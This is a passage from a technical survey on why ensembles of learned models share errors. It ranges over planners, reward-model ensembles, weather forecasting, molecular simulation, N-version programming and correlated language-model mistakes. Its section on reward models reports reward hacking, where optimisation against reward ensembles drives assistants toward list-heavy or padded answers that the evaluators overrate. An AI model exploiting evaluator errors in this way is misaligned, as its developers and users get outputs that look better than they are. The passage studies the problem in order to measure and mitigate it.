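Search also inflates ordinary errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, derive a bound for panels of models that score text, and the same mathematics covers models that score plans. Suppose the error of the members' average has variance $v$ and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. The average then overrates the best-scoring of $K$ candidates by an expected amount of at most

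$$\sqrt{2v\log K},$$

plus any offset common to all candidates.

Disagreement need not grow with this error. Suppose five members have Gaussian errors with standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation 0.9. By the earlier correlation formulas, the error of their average is typically about $0.96\sigma$ and their disagreement about $0.28\sigma$, a ratio of 3.4. If a planner then chooses the plan with the highest average from a thousand equally good ones, the expected error of the chosen plan is about $3.1\sigma$. Its expected disagreement stays the same, because in this model the members' average is statistically independent of their spread, so the ratio rises to 11. A multiplier tuned on randomly drawn plans would therefore be about three times too small for the plan that the planner executes. A cautious score makes this worse, since it favours plans with less disagreement than average.

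### Errors common to every plan

So far, "shared error" has meant an error that all ensemble members make about the same plan. A single model can also make the same error about every plan. This can't change which plan the planner chooses, because overrating every plan by 5 leaves their ranking the same. The error would matter only to something that needs absolute values, such as a verifier that compares predicted harm with a fixed limit.

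Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, use this distinction to work out why visual planners fail. Their world models predict the features of a future camera image, and a plan's cost is the distance between that prediction and the features of a goal image. The planner uses the cross-entropy method: it scores a batch of random action sequences, draws the next batch around the best of them, and repeats, with up to 9,000 evaluations per plan. Jia and colleagues write the cost of a plan $a$ as

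$$c(a)=c_{\text{real}}(a)+\epsilon(a),$$

where $c_{\text{real}}$ uses the image that the plan really leads to, and $\epsilon$ is the effect of the prediction error. Only the part of $\epsilon$ that varies between plans affects which one wins.

A failure was attributed to the search if the model scored a known solution to the same task better than everything the planner had tried, and to the scoring otherwise. On PushT, where a simulated pusher slides a T-shaped block to a target, the search was at fault in 29 of 34 failures with one model and 23 of 28 with another. On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the scoring was at fault in all 67 of the first model's failures.

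The Metaworld failures look like a selection effect. When the plan with the lowest predicted cost failed, its real cost was always higher than predicted, by a median factor of 2.3. Real costs correctly ranked a successful plan against a failed plan for the same task 98% of the time, but predicted costs did so only 25% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Predictions can do worse than chance here because the planner found many of the failed plans by searching for low predicted costs.

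Jia and colleagues then made the search four times larger. On Metaworld, the predicted cost fell in 108 of 112 tasks, but the changes in predicted cost were almost unrelated to the changes in real cost (rank correlation −0.10), and successes fell from 45 to 43. A second model's successes rose from 27 to 34, which could be chance. On PushT, the larger search raised the first model's successes from 62 to 70 out of 96.

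These experiments used one model at a time for planning, so their results don't show whether other models would have disagreed about the overrated plans. The results still matter for interpreting experiments with ensembles, because avoiding plans the models disagree about can't fix a planner's failure to find good plans. An ensemble may therefore bring little benefit on a task like PushT, even if its disagreement tracks error perfectly.

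### Seeds and recipes

In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) compared ensemble members from two families of visual world models, LeWorldModel and DINO-WM, on five simulated tasks. At each test state, they saved a fixed set of 128 candidate plans from the end of a search and ran each one in the simulator. Different models could then be used to choose among the same plans, whose outcomes were known.

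Average accuracy was a poor guide to these choices. Further training reduced prediction error in all 18 combinations of model, task and training recipe. Error fell by 23% in two of them, but one closed 57% of the gap between the original choices and those that perfect predictions would have produced, while the other closed 8%.

To measure shared error, the researchers took the 13 best plans at each state and correlated two models' errors on them, after removing differences in scale. The independent share is one minus this correlation. For models trained with the same recipe but different random seeds, the independent share was between 0 and 28%, so the correlation was at least 0.72. The researchers also built ensembles from three recipes, which differed in their training data and loss. The gains below are relative to using one model, in percentage points of the gap to perfect predictions.

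| Model and task | Independent share, one recipe | Independent share, mixed recipes | Gain, one recipe | Gain, mixed recipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, PushT | 0.20 | 0.29 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| LeWorldModel, Two-Room | 0.10 | 0.16 | 3.2 | 6.0 |
| LeWorldModel, Reacher | 0.13 | 0.16 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| LeWorldModel, Cube | 0.07 | 0.13 | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| DINO-WM, PushT | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| DINO-WM, Wall | 0.09 | 0.32 | 7.5 | 14.7 |

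Mixing recipes raised both the independent share and the gain in every row. None of the six improvements in gain was statistically significant alone, but if mixing made no difference and the rows were independent, the chance of all six improving would be 1 in 64. Most of the error was still shared. By the earlier formulas, averaging three members with an independent share of 0.32 removes about 21% of the squared error, and averaging any number of members would remove at most 32%.

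These low shares may not apply to ensembles trained from scratch. All the models for a given row started from the same released weights and trained for only 1,500 further updates, so they may lie in the same loss basin, like the fine-tuned copies that Hepburn and colleagues mention. The figures are still relevant to large world models, because fine-tuning one model several times may be the only practical way to get an ensemble of them.

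Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues also tested a disagreement penalty, which adds $\beta$ times the standard deviation of the members' standardised costs to the average of those costs. On the frozen plans, the median gain was 2.2 points without the penalty, 1.6 with $\beta=1$ and 0.7 with $\beta=2$. The penalty looked better when the planner used it throughout its search and replanned as it went, possibly because it then influenced which plans the planner generated instead of only reordering frozen ones. In that setting, success on PushT was 92.0% with the penalty and 90.8% without, a difference of only three scenes out of 250.

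Most of the benefit came from averaging. At one state in the Cube task, planning with each of three models alone produced a failing plan, but planning with their average produced one that left the cube 1.6 cm from its goal. On PushT, giving a single model three times as many samples left success at 89.3%, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the ensemble's advantage. An ensemble can therefore improve a planner's choices by cancelling errors, even if disagreement among its models is a poor indicator of the errors that remain.

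### Highest, middle or lowest prediction

*Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026) compares rules for combining an ensemble's predictions in an agent that is still learning from its environment. The agent predicts the return of every candidate plan with each of its five dynamics models. By default, it uses the highest of the five predictions to choose actions and the median to train its estimate of long-term value. Optimism makes sense for such an agent because acting on an overestimate produces the data that corrects it.

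The default scheme, which used the highest prediction for acting, did badly on Ant, a simulated four-legged body whose episodes end early if it becomes unstable. The planner favoured plans that scored highly under one ensemble member but not the others, and small model errors then ended the episode. A more cautious scheme, which used the lowest prediction for training and the median for acting, performed substantially better. The experiment changed both rules at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of using the lowest prediction. The agent kept the highest prediction for acting in manipulation tasks and HalfCheetah, where episodes don't end early.

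Such a comparison cannot reveal errors that all the members share, because the rules give different scores only where the members disagree. In the pool of eight plans, the maximum picks G and earns −4. The median and the minimum both pick H and earn 0, which is better, but H is still a plan that every member overestimates. The Ant result therefore shows that some harmful overestimates were not shared, but it does not show how many were shared.

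### Reward models and panels of judges

The same problem arises in language-model training with ensembles of reward models, which predict human preferences rather than physical states. A reward model is a network trained on human comparisons to score a language model's answers. Developers train the language model to earn high scores, or draw $n$ answers and keep the one with the highest score, much as a planner picks the best of its random plans. Both methods can find answers that the reward model overrates.

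Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, consider combining several reward models by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. They state the same condition for using the lowest score as applies to worst-case planning. After experiments with synthetic preference labels, they view ensembles favourably.

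Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference labels and reached a more mixed conclusion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times as a reward model, again with different seeds. This gave them two kinds of five-member ensemble, one whose members had different pretraining seeds and one whose members shared a pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning.

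Reward models of the same size were all about equally accurate on familiar data, but they diverged on answers that a search had selected. Two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. When one reward model picked the best answers, models with the same pretraining also rated them too highly, while models with different pretraining gave them lower scores.

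In a summarisation task, the largest reward models were used to select summaries, and a larger evaluation model compared these with summaries from the original system. It ranked the selected summary higher 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and 90% with an ensemble whose members differed in pretraining. Taking the lowest of the members' scores worked less well overall than other ways of combining them, and the plain average was usually the best or close to it.

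Even the ensembles with different pretraining shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to score highly with such an ensemble, about half its answers became lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the human data. Training against three of the five members separately had the same effect. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the answers into a region where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

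Varying the ensemble members before fine-tuning therefore helps, which agrees with the finding that visual world models started from the same weights had only a small share of independent error. But it helps only partly, because members pretrained with different seeds still have the same architecture, train on the same kind of text, and learn from the same human comparisons.

Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores from an ensemble of judges can reveal the error the judges share. Adding any function of the answers to their true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. In the pool of eight plans, the predictions of 7.8, 8.0 and 8.2 for H would be the same if its true value were 8. Distinguishing a shared error from accurate predictions requires either evidence from outside the ensemble or an assumption about how the errors arise.

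The outside evidence can also mislead. If another learned judge supplies the "true" quality, that judge's mistakes appear in every member's measured error and look exactly like errors the members share. Afrin and Shihab relied on such a judge when they found that a panel of four judges was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, which limits that finding.

Their test on school mathematics problems avoided this difficulty because the answers are either right or wrong. Five judges scored 32 answers to each of 120 problems. Ranking answers by their lowest score from any judge selected a correct answer 10.8% of the time, compared with 10.0% for ranking by average score. No rule was clearly better than the average. Using five judges instead of one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Only 3% of the generated answers were correct, and 59%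 of the problems had no correct answer to choose, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference between the rules.

### When pessimism helps for another reason

Papers on offline reinforcement learning often support a disagreement penalty by showing that it raises returns. That would be indirect evidence that disagreement tracks model error if model error caused the low returns without the penalty. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this assumption by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics. This reduced the model error and every penalty based on it to zero, so performance should have improved if the assumption were correct.

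The table compares a leading penalty-based method with the paper's own alternative, which has no dynamics penalty. Each score is the average for one robot over three D4RL datasets.

| Robot | Penalty method, learned model | Penalty method, true dynamics | Alternative, learned model | Alternative, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
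| Walker2d | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

The penalty method collapsed on two of the three robots when it was given a perfect model. Sims and colleagues attribute this to cutting rollouts short. Every rollout starts from a recorded state and runs for $k$ steps. Some states take at least $k$ steps to reach from any recorded state, so they appear only at the end of a rollout. The algorithm uses its value estimate for such a state to update the states before it, but no rollout continues from there, so nothing corrects the estimate. The policy then heads for whichever of these states the algorithm overrates. In a simple two-dimensional task, supplying the correct values at 0.4% of states fixed the problem.

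The alternative method trains several value functions and uses the lowest of their estimates, which makes its estimates for these uncorrected states conservative. Sims and colleagues found that the usual dynamics penalties correlate with the disagreement among those value functions. They conclude that the penalties had been correcting the value estimates by accident, because both kinds of disagreement tend to be high far from the data.

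The collapse under true dynamics shows that the penalty did something other than correct model errors, but on its own it doesn't show that the learned model's errors were harmless. The third column of scores is stronger evidence for that, because the alternative nearly matched the penalty method on a learned model without penalising its errors. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that the models for these benchmarks are very accurate and that dynamics errors could matter more elsewhere. The problem also weakens as rollouts get longer, and it doesn't arise for a planner that never uses a learned value estimate.

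This means that higher returns can't replace direct measurements like those Lu, Ball and colleagues made on two of these robots, though it doesn't contradict their results.

### A rule missing from every model

Some errors leave no trace in the data that all members share. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, studied code world models, in which a language model writes the dynamics as a program. An acceptance test runs the program against sampled transitions and approves it if the predictions match. If a fraction $r$ of random runs would trigger some rare rule, the probability that $N$ independent runs all miss it is

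$$(1-r)^N.$$

In one test environment, a cart can collect a small reward on the left or a much larger one on the right, but a wall blocks the way to the larger one. With the wall at its farthest position, only 0.24% of random runs touched it. At that rate, there is a 79% chance that none of 100 random runs would touch the wall, and it would take about 1,250 runs to have a 95% chance that at least one would.

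Whenever the sample contained no contact with the wall, the language model wrote a program that left the wall out, and the program passed the test. The program was exact everywhere except at the wall, but the planner chose to drive right, hit the wall and stayed there, losing nearly all the return it could have earned by going left.

Aguilar Martín tested the programs one at a time, but an ensemble of five programs written from the same wall-free sample would most likely show no disagreement, because all five would predict that the cart coasts through to the large reward. A few programs did contain an invented barrier that nothing in their sample contradicted, and including one of these would have made the ensemble's members disagree.

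Models sometimes missed the rule even when the sample contained evidence of it. In the environments with one-dimensional motion, GPT-5.x models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts when the sample included contacts. In a two-dimensional environment, where a region of the plane stops the moving object, none of 156 attempts recovered the rule. Most often, the program used a threshold on one coordinate instead of the region. Ensemble members could all make this error too, although their thresholds might differ.

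Stricter matching in the acceptance test wouldn't have caught the missing wall, because the test only checks states that random runs visit. About 2% of the exploited planner's queries fell in the region where the test provably constrained the program.

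## Records from learned simulators in science and from independently built systems

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the inputs on which they tested a model. Weather forecasters can't do this, and they learn the size of their errors within days. A learned weather model is a world model without actions. It predicts the state of the atmosphere 6 or 12 hours ahead and repeats this step in rollouts of up to 15 days.

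### Record heat

The members of a weather ensemble are alternative forecasts, which need not come from separately trained networks. GenCast generates each forecast from random noise, so a single network can produce any number of members. FGN combines four independently trained networks and gets more members by perturbing each of them. Most of the spread therefore reflects the range of outcomes a single network predicts, and only FGN's spread includes some disagreement between separately trained networks.

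Training also shapes FGN's spread directly, because it minimises the continuous ranked probability score. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compute this score in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* as the members' average distance from the outcome, minus half the average distance between two members. Lower scores are better, so the subtraction rewards spread. Suppose the temperature will be 0 or 10 degrees with equal odds. Members that all predict 5 score 5, while members drawn at random from the two possible temperatures score 2.5 on average. The usual loss for a deep ensemble has no term that rewards members for differing.

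Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, compared both models with the physics-based ensemble of the European weather centre, ECMWF, on air temperatures over land in 2022. They counted a record whenever the temperature exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour. They also tested a version of the physics-based ensemble that they had statistically corrected using its errors in 2018 and 2019.

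| Ensemble | Records observed per record forecast | Records above every member | Same, at weather stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 1.48 | 39–45% | 62–63% |
| Physics-based, corrected | 0.72 | 9–16% | not given |
| GenCast | 0.94–0.96 | 11–21% | 50–52% |
| FGN | 0.97 | 9–17% | 50–52% |

The physics-based ensemble had too little spread, only 0.65 to 0.7 times its typical error at short range. The learned ensembles' spread matched their error well, even when Wessel and colleagues sorted the forecasts by spread, except that GenCast's largest spreads were slightly too small. Over the whole year, then, errors were larger where spread was larger, and the forecast probabilities stayed reliable for records.

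The share of records that exceeded every ensemble member is harder to interpret, because selecting records after the fact favors cases that turned out hotter than forecast. If 64 members are calibrated, the outcome should exceed all of them in one of every 65 forecasts on average, but more often among records. The corrected ensemble also missed few records, but its predicted distribution was so wide that it forecast too many. A planner selects by forecast rather than by outcome, so the first column of figures is a better guide for it.

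Ensemble members could agree and still be wrong. London broke its temperature record on 19 July 2022. The physics-based ensemble members converged as the date approached, but all of them were too cool at both 36 and 12 hours ahead. The learned ensembles, GenCast's in particular, still assigned substantial probability to temperatures near the true one.

These results contrast with those of Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. Wessel and colleagues object that the earlier study mainly tested models that give a single forecast. Training on squared error makes these models estimate the average outcome, which understates extremes. A single forecast also has no spread, so the study can't show whether an ensemble would have given a warning.

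The learned models do worse against station measurements than in the other columns, which use ECMWF's own estimate of the weather as the truth. Both models had trained on such estimates. At 5,778 weather stations, about half the records lay above every ensemble member. A station measures one spot, while a forecast covers a grid cell up to 28 km wide, so some of this gap probably comes from local detail that no member could represent.

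But Wessel and colleagues also found that learned models inherit the biases of their training data. When they treated ERA5, an older reconstruction of past weather, as the truth, much of the learned models' advantage disappeared. ERA5 contained 622,799 records for 2022 and the newer estimate 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. If every ensemble member learns from the same reconstruction, they all share its errors, and the spread between them can't show those errors.

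### Storms stronger than the forecasts

A local record isn't necessarily outside the training data, since a temperature that is unheard of in London may be common in Madrid. Wessel and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out failures of extrapolation. They point to a more direct test, retraining the model without extreme events, and cite a 2025 paper by Sun and colleagues on "gray swan" tropical cyclones. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* defines a gray swan as an extreme event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record. Chalumeau and colleagues list the cyclone paper among those that exposed substantial shortcomings in learned forecasts. To test whether disagreement grows with error, researchers would have to retrain several models without the strong storms and compare the spread of their forecasts with the size of the error.

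Chalumeau and colleagues tested learned ensembles, including FGN and GenCast, on 178 real cyclones. In 2025, FGN predicted storm positions better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could score. But both FGN and GenCast underestimated peak winds at short and intermediate range, and their members varied too little. At a given location, the strongest wind of the forecast period fell outside the range of all 49 members too often, and more often above it than below.

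They included only storms that reached hurricane strength, which could make even a well-calibrated ensemble look too weak. But the physics-based ensemble was tested on the same storms, and its spread was too wide rather than too narrow, so the selection probably doesn't fully explain the result.

The weak storms were also physically plausible. Strong winds go with low central pressure, and the rank correlation between the two was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, close to the −0.88 in the reference data. A check for physical consistency would therefore probably not flag these forecasts as wrong.

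One possible cause is ERA5, which underestimates cyclone winds and on which both models first trained. Their winds stayed closer to ERA5's even after fine-tuning on data with stronger storms, though Chalumeau and colleagues caution that this resemblance doesn't prove ERA5 is the cause. If it is, adding ensemble members won't fix the bias. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* introduces a model that can produce 1,000 members, which its developers say capture rare events better than the usual 50. That makes sense for outcomes to which the model assigns a low probability. An outcome with a predicted probability of 1 in 200 has only a 22% chance of appearing among 50 members but will almost certainly appear among 1,000. More members won't help if the model wrongly assigns an outcome zero probability.

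The heat results show that trained spread can stay about the right size on rare events, but they don't show that separately trained world models will disagree where they err. A planner's search can also favor the predictions its model most overrates, whereas weather forecasts aren't selected this way.

### Simulated molecules

Molecular simulation comes closer to such a search. A learned interatomic potential predicts the energy $E$ of an arrangement of atoms, and the slope of that energy gives the force on each atom. The simulation repeatedly moves the atoms a tiny step and recomputes the forces. An energy error that is the same for every arrangement doesn't change the forces, just as an error common to every plan doesn't change which plan scores best.

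Errors that differ between arrangements do change where the simulation goes. At temperature $T$, a long simulation visits each arrangement in proportion to $e^{-E/k_BT}$, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. If the potential underestimates one arrangement's energy by $\delta$, the simulation visits it too often, compared with correctly predicted arrangements, by a factor of

$$e^{\delta/k_BT}.$$

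At room temperature $k_BT$ is about 0.026 electronvolts, so if the model underestimates an arrangement's energy by 0.1 electronvolts, the simulation visits that arrangement about 50 times too often. Planners have a similar bias towards plans whose value is overestimated.

The evidence on ensembles in this field resembles that from the walking robot, where disagreement ranked errors well but greatly underestimated their size. The review *Neural Network Potentials for Chemistry* (2022) reports that ensembles of potentials are often overconfident. *Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials does not consistently outperform model* (2023) compared ensembles on three datasets with three methods that need only one network and less computation. Ensembles were consistently good at ranking uncertainty outside the training domain and gave the most robust potentials. A single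 network's predicted noise identified large errors mostly inside the training domain. On the simulated robots of Lu, Ball and colleagues, by contrast, predicted noise ranked errors almost as well as disagreement did, even in states reached by policies that exploited the model.

These ensembles are commonly used to choose arrangements for a slow but accurate calculation, whose results are then added to the training data. A good ranking is enough for this use. A chemist can also run that calculation before relying on the simulation. A planner often can't check a prediction without trying the action, so it depends more on the size of the disagreement.

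### A bias that averaging leaves in place

Shared error is easier to see in particle physics because physicists can compute the right answer. In *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once*, Bahl, Elmer and colleagues (2026) trained networks to replace a slow calculation of the squared amplitude of a collision, which determines how likely the collision is. Their dataset has 1.1 million collisions in which two gluons produce two photons and a gluon.

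Small networks, with one hidden layer of 32 units, overestimated 55.52% of cases. Averaging didn't help, since the rate was the same for a single member and the full ensemble. The networks did worst on the rare large values, where the average overestimate reached almost 100 times the true value. Training ten times longer made no significant difference. Networks with three layers of 128 units reduced the bias at large values by up to a factor of 100, although some remained where training data were sparse.

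In another test, adding members improved accuracy at first, but the gains levelled off. The average relative error of an $N$-member ensemble followed a curve of the form

$$a+\frac{b}{\sqrt N},$$

and flattened out at about 0.00005. The earlier formula for correlated errors predicts this pattern: the members' private errors cancel and the shared error stays.

The same experiments show a problem with using predicted noise to cover the bias. Suppose every member has a shared bias of 1 and a private error with standard deviation 3, and its predicted noise captures both, so it is $\sqrt{1+9}$, or about 3.2. With 100 members, the typical error of their average is about 1.04, so each member's predicted noise is about three times too large for the average. Dividing it by $\sqrt{100}$, as if all the error were private, gives 0.32, which is about three times too small. Bahl and colleagues found both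 problems in their noise-free data.

Training one more network to predict the errors that remained after averaging greatly improved the calibration. This worked because correct answers were available throughout the tested region, but nobody has them for a world model outside its recorded data.

Bahl and colleagues also report that the uncertainty learned by ensembles and Bayesian networks reveals gaps in the training data. An ensemble's uncertainty can therefore reveal missing data without revealing a bias caused by the limited size of its networks. Developers can reduce that bias by enlarging the networks, but not by adding more copies of a small one.

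### Programs written by separate people

The members of these learned ensembles all train on the same kind of data, and most share an architecture. Software engineers have sought more independence through N-version programming, in which several people or teams write a program from the same specification and the system follows the majority. If each of $N$ versions fails with probability $p$ and the failures are independent, they all fail together with probability $p^N$.

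Knight and Leveson tested whether independently written versions of a program fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more tests and checked the answers against an extensively tested reference program.

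Six of the versions never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of tests. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, more than one would have failed on about 127 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, almost ten times as many, and on two of them eight versions failed together. One version from Virginia failed on 323 tests, and one from California failed on all of the same tests.

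Some of these failures came from similar mistakes. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle they form at one of the points, which should be 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed every time the second did. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong at limited numerical precision. But that mistake made several versions fail on the same test only eight times, so the same mistake doesn't always produce the same failures.

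Despite the factor of ten, comparing two versions would still have exposed at least 96% of failures on random tests. The failure counts imply that when one version failed, another chosen at random also failed on that test only about 2% of the time. Leaving out one unreliable program, which caused half of all the failures, raises that figure to at most 4%. About one random test in 800 made more than one version fail. Comparison is harder to rely on with a planner, because a search that favoured such inputs could find them much more often.

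Knight and Leveson stress that they studied one small application and that a system with many versions might still reach the required reliability. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify the assumption that programs fail independently when the required reliability is extremely high. For example, if two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs and their failures are independent, they will fail together about once in 10 billion runs. A million tests without a joint failure would provide almost no evidence about whether the true rate was a thousand times higher. Random testing is limited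 in the same way as a means of showing that the models in an ensemble of world models almost never err together.

### Language models with the same wrong answer

Language models from different developers are a modern counterpart to separately written programs, although their training data may overlap heavily. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. It finds that errors are correlated, and substantially more so between models that share a developer or base architecture and between more accurate models. If world models follow the same pattern, improving an ensemble's members could mostly remove the errors on which they differ. The ensemble would then be right more often, but its disagreement would reveal less of the remaining error.

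*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports stronger agreement in a narrower field. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The paper attributes the shortfall to correlated errors, but a vote can also do worse than the best model because weaker models outnumber it.

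At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the same questions. This resembles the condition for worst-case planning, which needs only one member that doesn't overestimate a plan. The rate is good for questions the planner didn't choose, but a planner's search could lead it to cases like the remaining 1.6%, where every model was wrong.

When every model is wrong, their answers may still differ. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models answered incorrectly. If the models had picked at random among the nine wrong options for each question, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share ranged roughly evenly from 23% to 100%, so on many of these questions the models disagreed enough to give a warning. On one question all 37 models gave the same wrong answer, and on six more 36 of them did. The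 answer key may be wrong on some of these, which would look the same as an error the models share.

These figures are limited evidence about world models because they come from multiple-choice questions, where two language models either pick the same wrong option or don't. Two world models can both overestimate a speed but by different amounts, and that difference reveals part of their common error.

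The closest link is to world models that a language model writes as code. If models from five developers each wrote the program, instead of one model writing it five times, they might produce different wrong rules where the evidence is present but hard to interpret, as with the two-dimensional region that Aguilar Martín's models never recovered. Using several developers' models would help much less with the wall that was missing from the sample.

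## Trials of remedies, and how to test a given set of models

Ensemble members can agree on a wrong prediction for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another. For example, separate trunks let members represent the same scene differently, but the members still can't learn a rule that is missing from all the training data.

### Too little spread away from the data

Training can erase the random differences between members even in directions the data never cover. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make those differences permanent. Member $k$ predicts the sum

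$$f_k(x)+p_k(x),$$

where $p_k$ is a random network that never changes and $f_k$ is a network trained so that the sum fits the data. Near the records, $f_k$ has to cancel whatever $p_k$ gets wrong, so the members agree. Away from them, nothing forces the cancellation, and each member keeps some of its own random function. This is the additive form of the randomised priors discussed earlier, which can give exact posterior samples in linear models.

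Their clearest test is a grid of $N$ rows in which an agent falls one row per step and chooses to move left or right. Each move right carries a small penalty, and the agent reaches the reward only if it moves right at every step. With 60 rows, an agent choosing at random would reach the reward about once in a billion billion attempts. An ensemble of 20 value estimates with fixed random networks solved large grids, while ensembles without them solved only smaller ones. Regularising each member's weights towards their starting values, the other common way to preserve random differences, hardly helped. On a harder version of the pole-and-cart task, only the ensemble with fixed random networks ever earned a positive reward.

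An ordinary ensemble that has seen no reward can learn to predict zero everywhere, so no member predicts that anything is worth trying. A planner faces the opposite danger, that every member predicts a good outcome for a bad plan. Osband and colleagues note that their method could also train world models, but they tested it only on value estimates. Success there requires at least one member to be optimistic enough, whereas worst-case planning needs one that is pessimistic enough.

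Whether at least one member avoids overestimating a plan depends heavily on the scale of the random functions. Suppose the members' common extrapolation overestimates a plan by 5, and each member's fixed network adds an independent Gaussian amount with mean zero and standard deviation $\beta$. The table gives the chance that at least one member does not overestimate the plan.

| $\beta$ | 5 members | 20 members |
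|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% |
| 2.5 | 11% | 37% |
| 5 | 58% | 97% |
| 10 | 84% | 99.9% |

Adding members doesn't help if $\beta$ is too small, but a large $\beta$ makes the planner pass over good options. With 20 members and $\beta = 10$, the lowest prediction for an unfamiliar plan is on average about 19 below the common extrapolation, even if that extrapolation is exactly right. Osband and colleagues leave open which prior functions suit which problems, and the question can't be settled from the records.

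### Members that learn the same pattern

A fixed random function doesn't stop the members' trainable parts from all relying on the same shortcut. In the warehouse example, all the members may still predict a crate's weight mainly from its colour. Mixing training recipes might vary what they learn, but two methods from image classification address the problem more directly. They reward the members for disagreeing about inputs with no recorded outputs, such as pictures of blue crates, while still fitting the records.

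Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train complete models one after another, a method they call D-BAT. With two classes, the second model pays a penalty on each unlabelled input of

$$-\log\big[p_1(0)\,p_2(1)+p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big],$$

where $p_i(y)$ is the probability that model $i$ gives to class $y$. If both models give class 1 a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 1.71. If the second model switches to 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.20. A model that relies on the same feature as the first can't easily make that switch and still fit the training data.

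In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) train several heads on a shared network. They point out that two heads could disagree on every input while using the same feature, if one reversed the other's answer. Their method, DivDis, therefore minimises the mutual information between the heads' predictions across the unlabelled inputs, to make those predictions statistically independent.

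In Lee and colleagues' hardest bird-recognition test, every training picture showed a waterbird on water or a landbird on land, so the background alone identified the class. The test set also contained birds on the wrong background. Accuracy on the worst-handled combination of bird and background was 34.8% for an ordinary two-member ensemble and 82.4% for DivDis, after the team used a few labelled test images to pick the better of DivDis's two heads. Picking the better member of the ordinary ensemble in the same way gave 36.0%, so DivDis's gain came from its training. A worst-case planner could keep both heads and use the lower prediction, so it wouldn't have to pick between them.

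How well D-BAT and DivDis work depends heavily on the unlabelled inputs, though. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, varied how often the shortcut gave the right answer on those inputs. D-BAT worked best when the shortcut was always wrong, and DivDis when it was right half the time. Away from its best setting, each method lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy. If the shortcut is right on every unlabelled input, neither method can separate it from the true rule. The owner of the warehouse robot would have to know how often colour predicts weight among unweighed crates.

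Benoit and colleagues also found no meaningful improvement from training more than two models. The second-best choice of architecture and pretraining scored up to 20 points worse than the best, and the best choice changed with the unlabelled data.

All these tests involve classification, where two models can disagree only by choosing different classes. Predictions of speed or position can differ by any amount, so a designer would have to decide how much disagreement to reward. A flexible network can also fit the records and predict almost anything elsewhere. If training rewards disagreement on unfamiliar inputs, the ensemble members will disagree on all of them, including those an ordinary network predicts well, and their disagreement will indicate novelty rather than error. The method seems most useful when a designer already suspects a particular shortcut and can supply inputs where it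 fails.

### Error that disagreement leaves out

Instead of inferring error from disagreement, a developer can train another model to predict it. *DEUP* (2021) proposes this under the name direct epistemic uncertainty prediction. An error predictor $e(x)$ learns the main model's expected loss from its errors on data it did not train on. Subtracting an estimate $a(x)$ of the loss due to randomness in the world leaves

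$$u(x)=e(x)-a(x).$$

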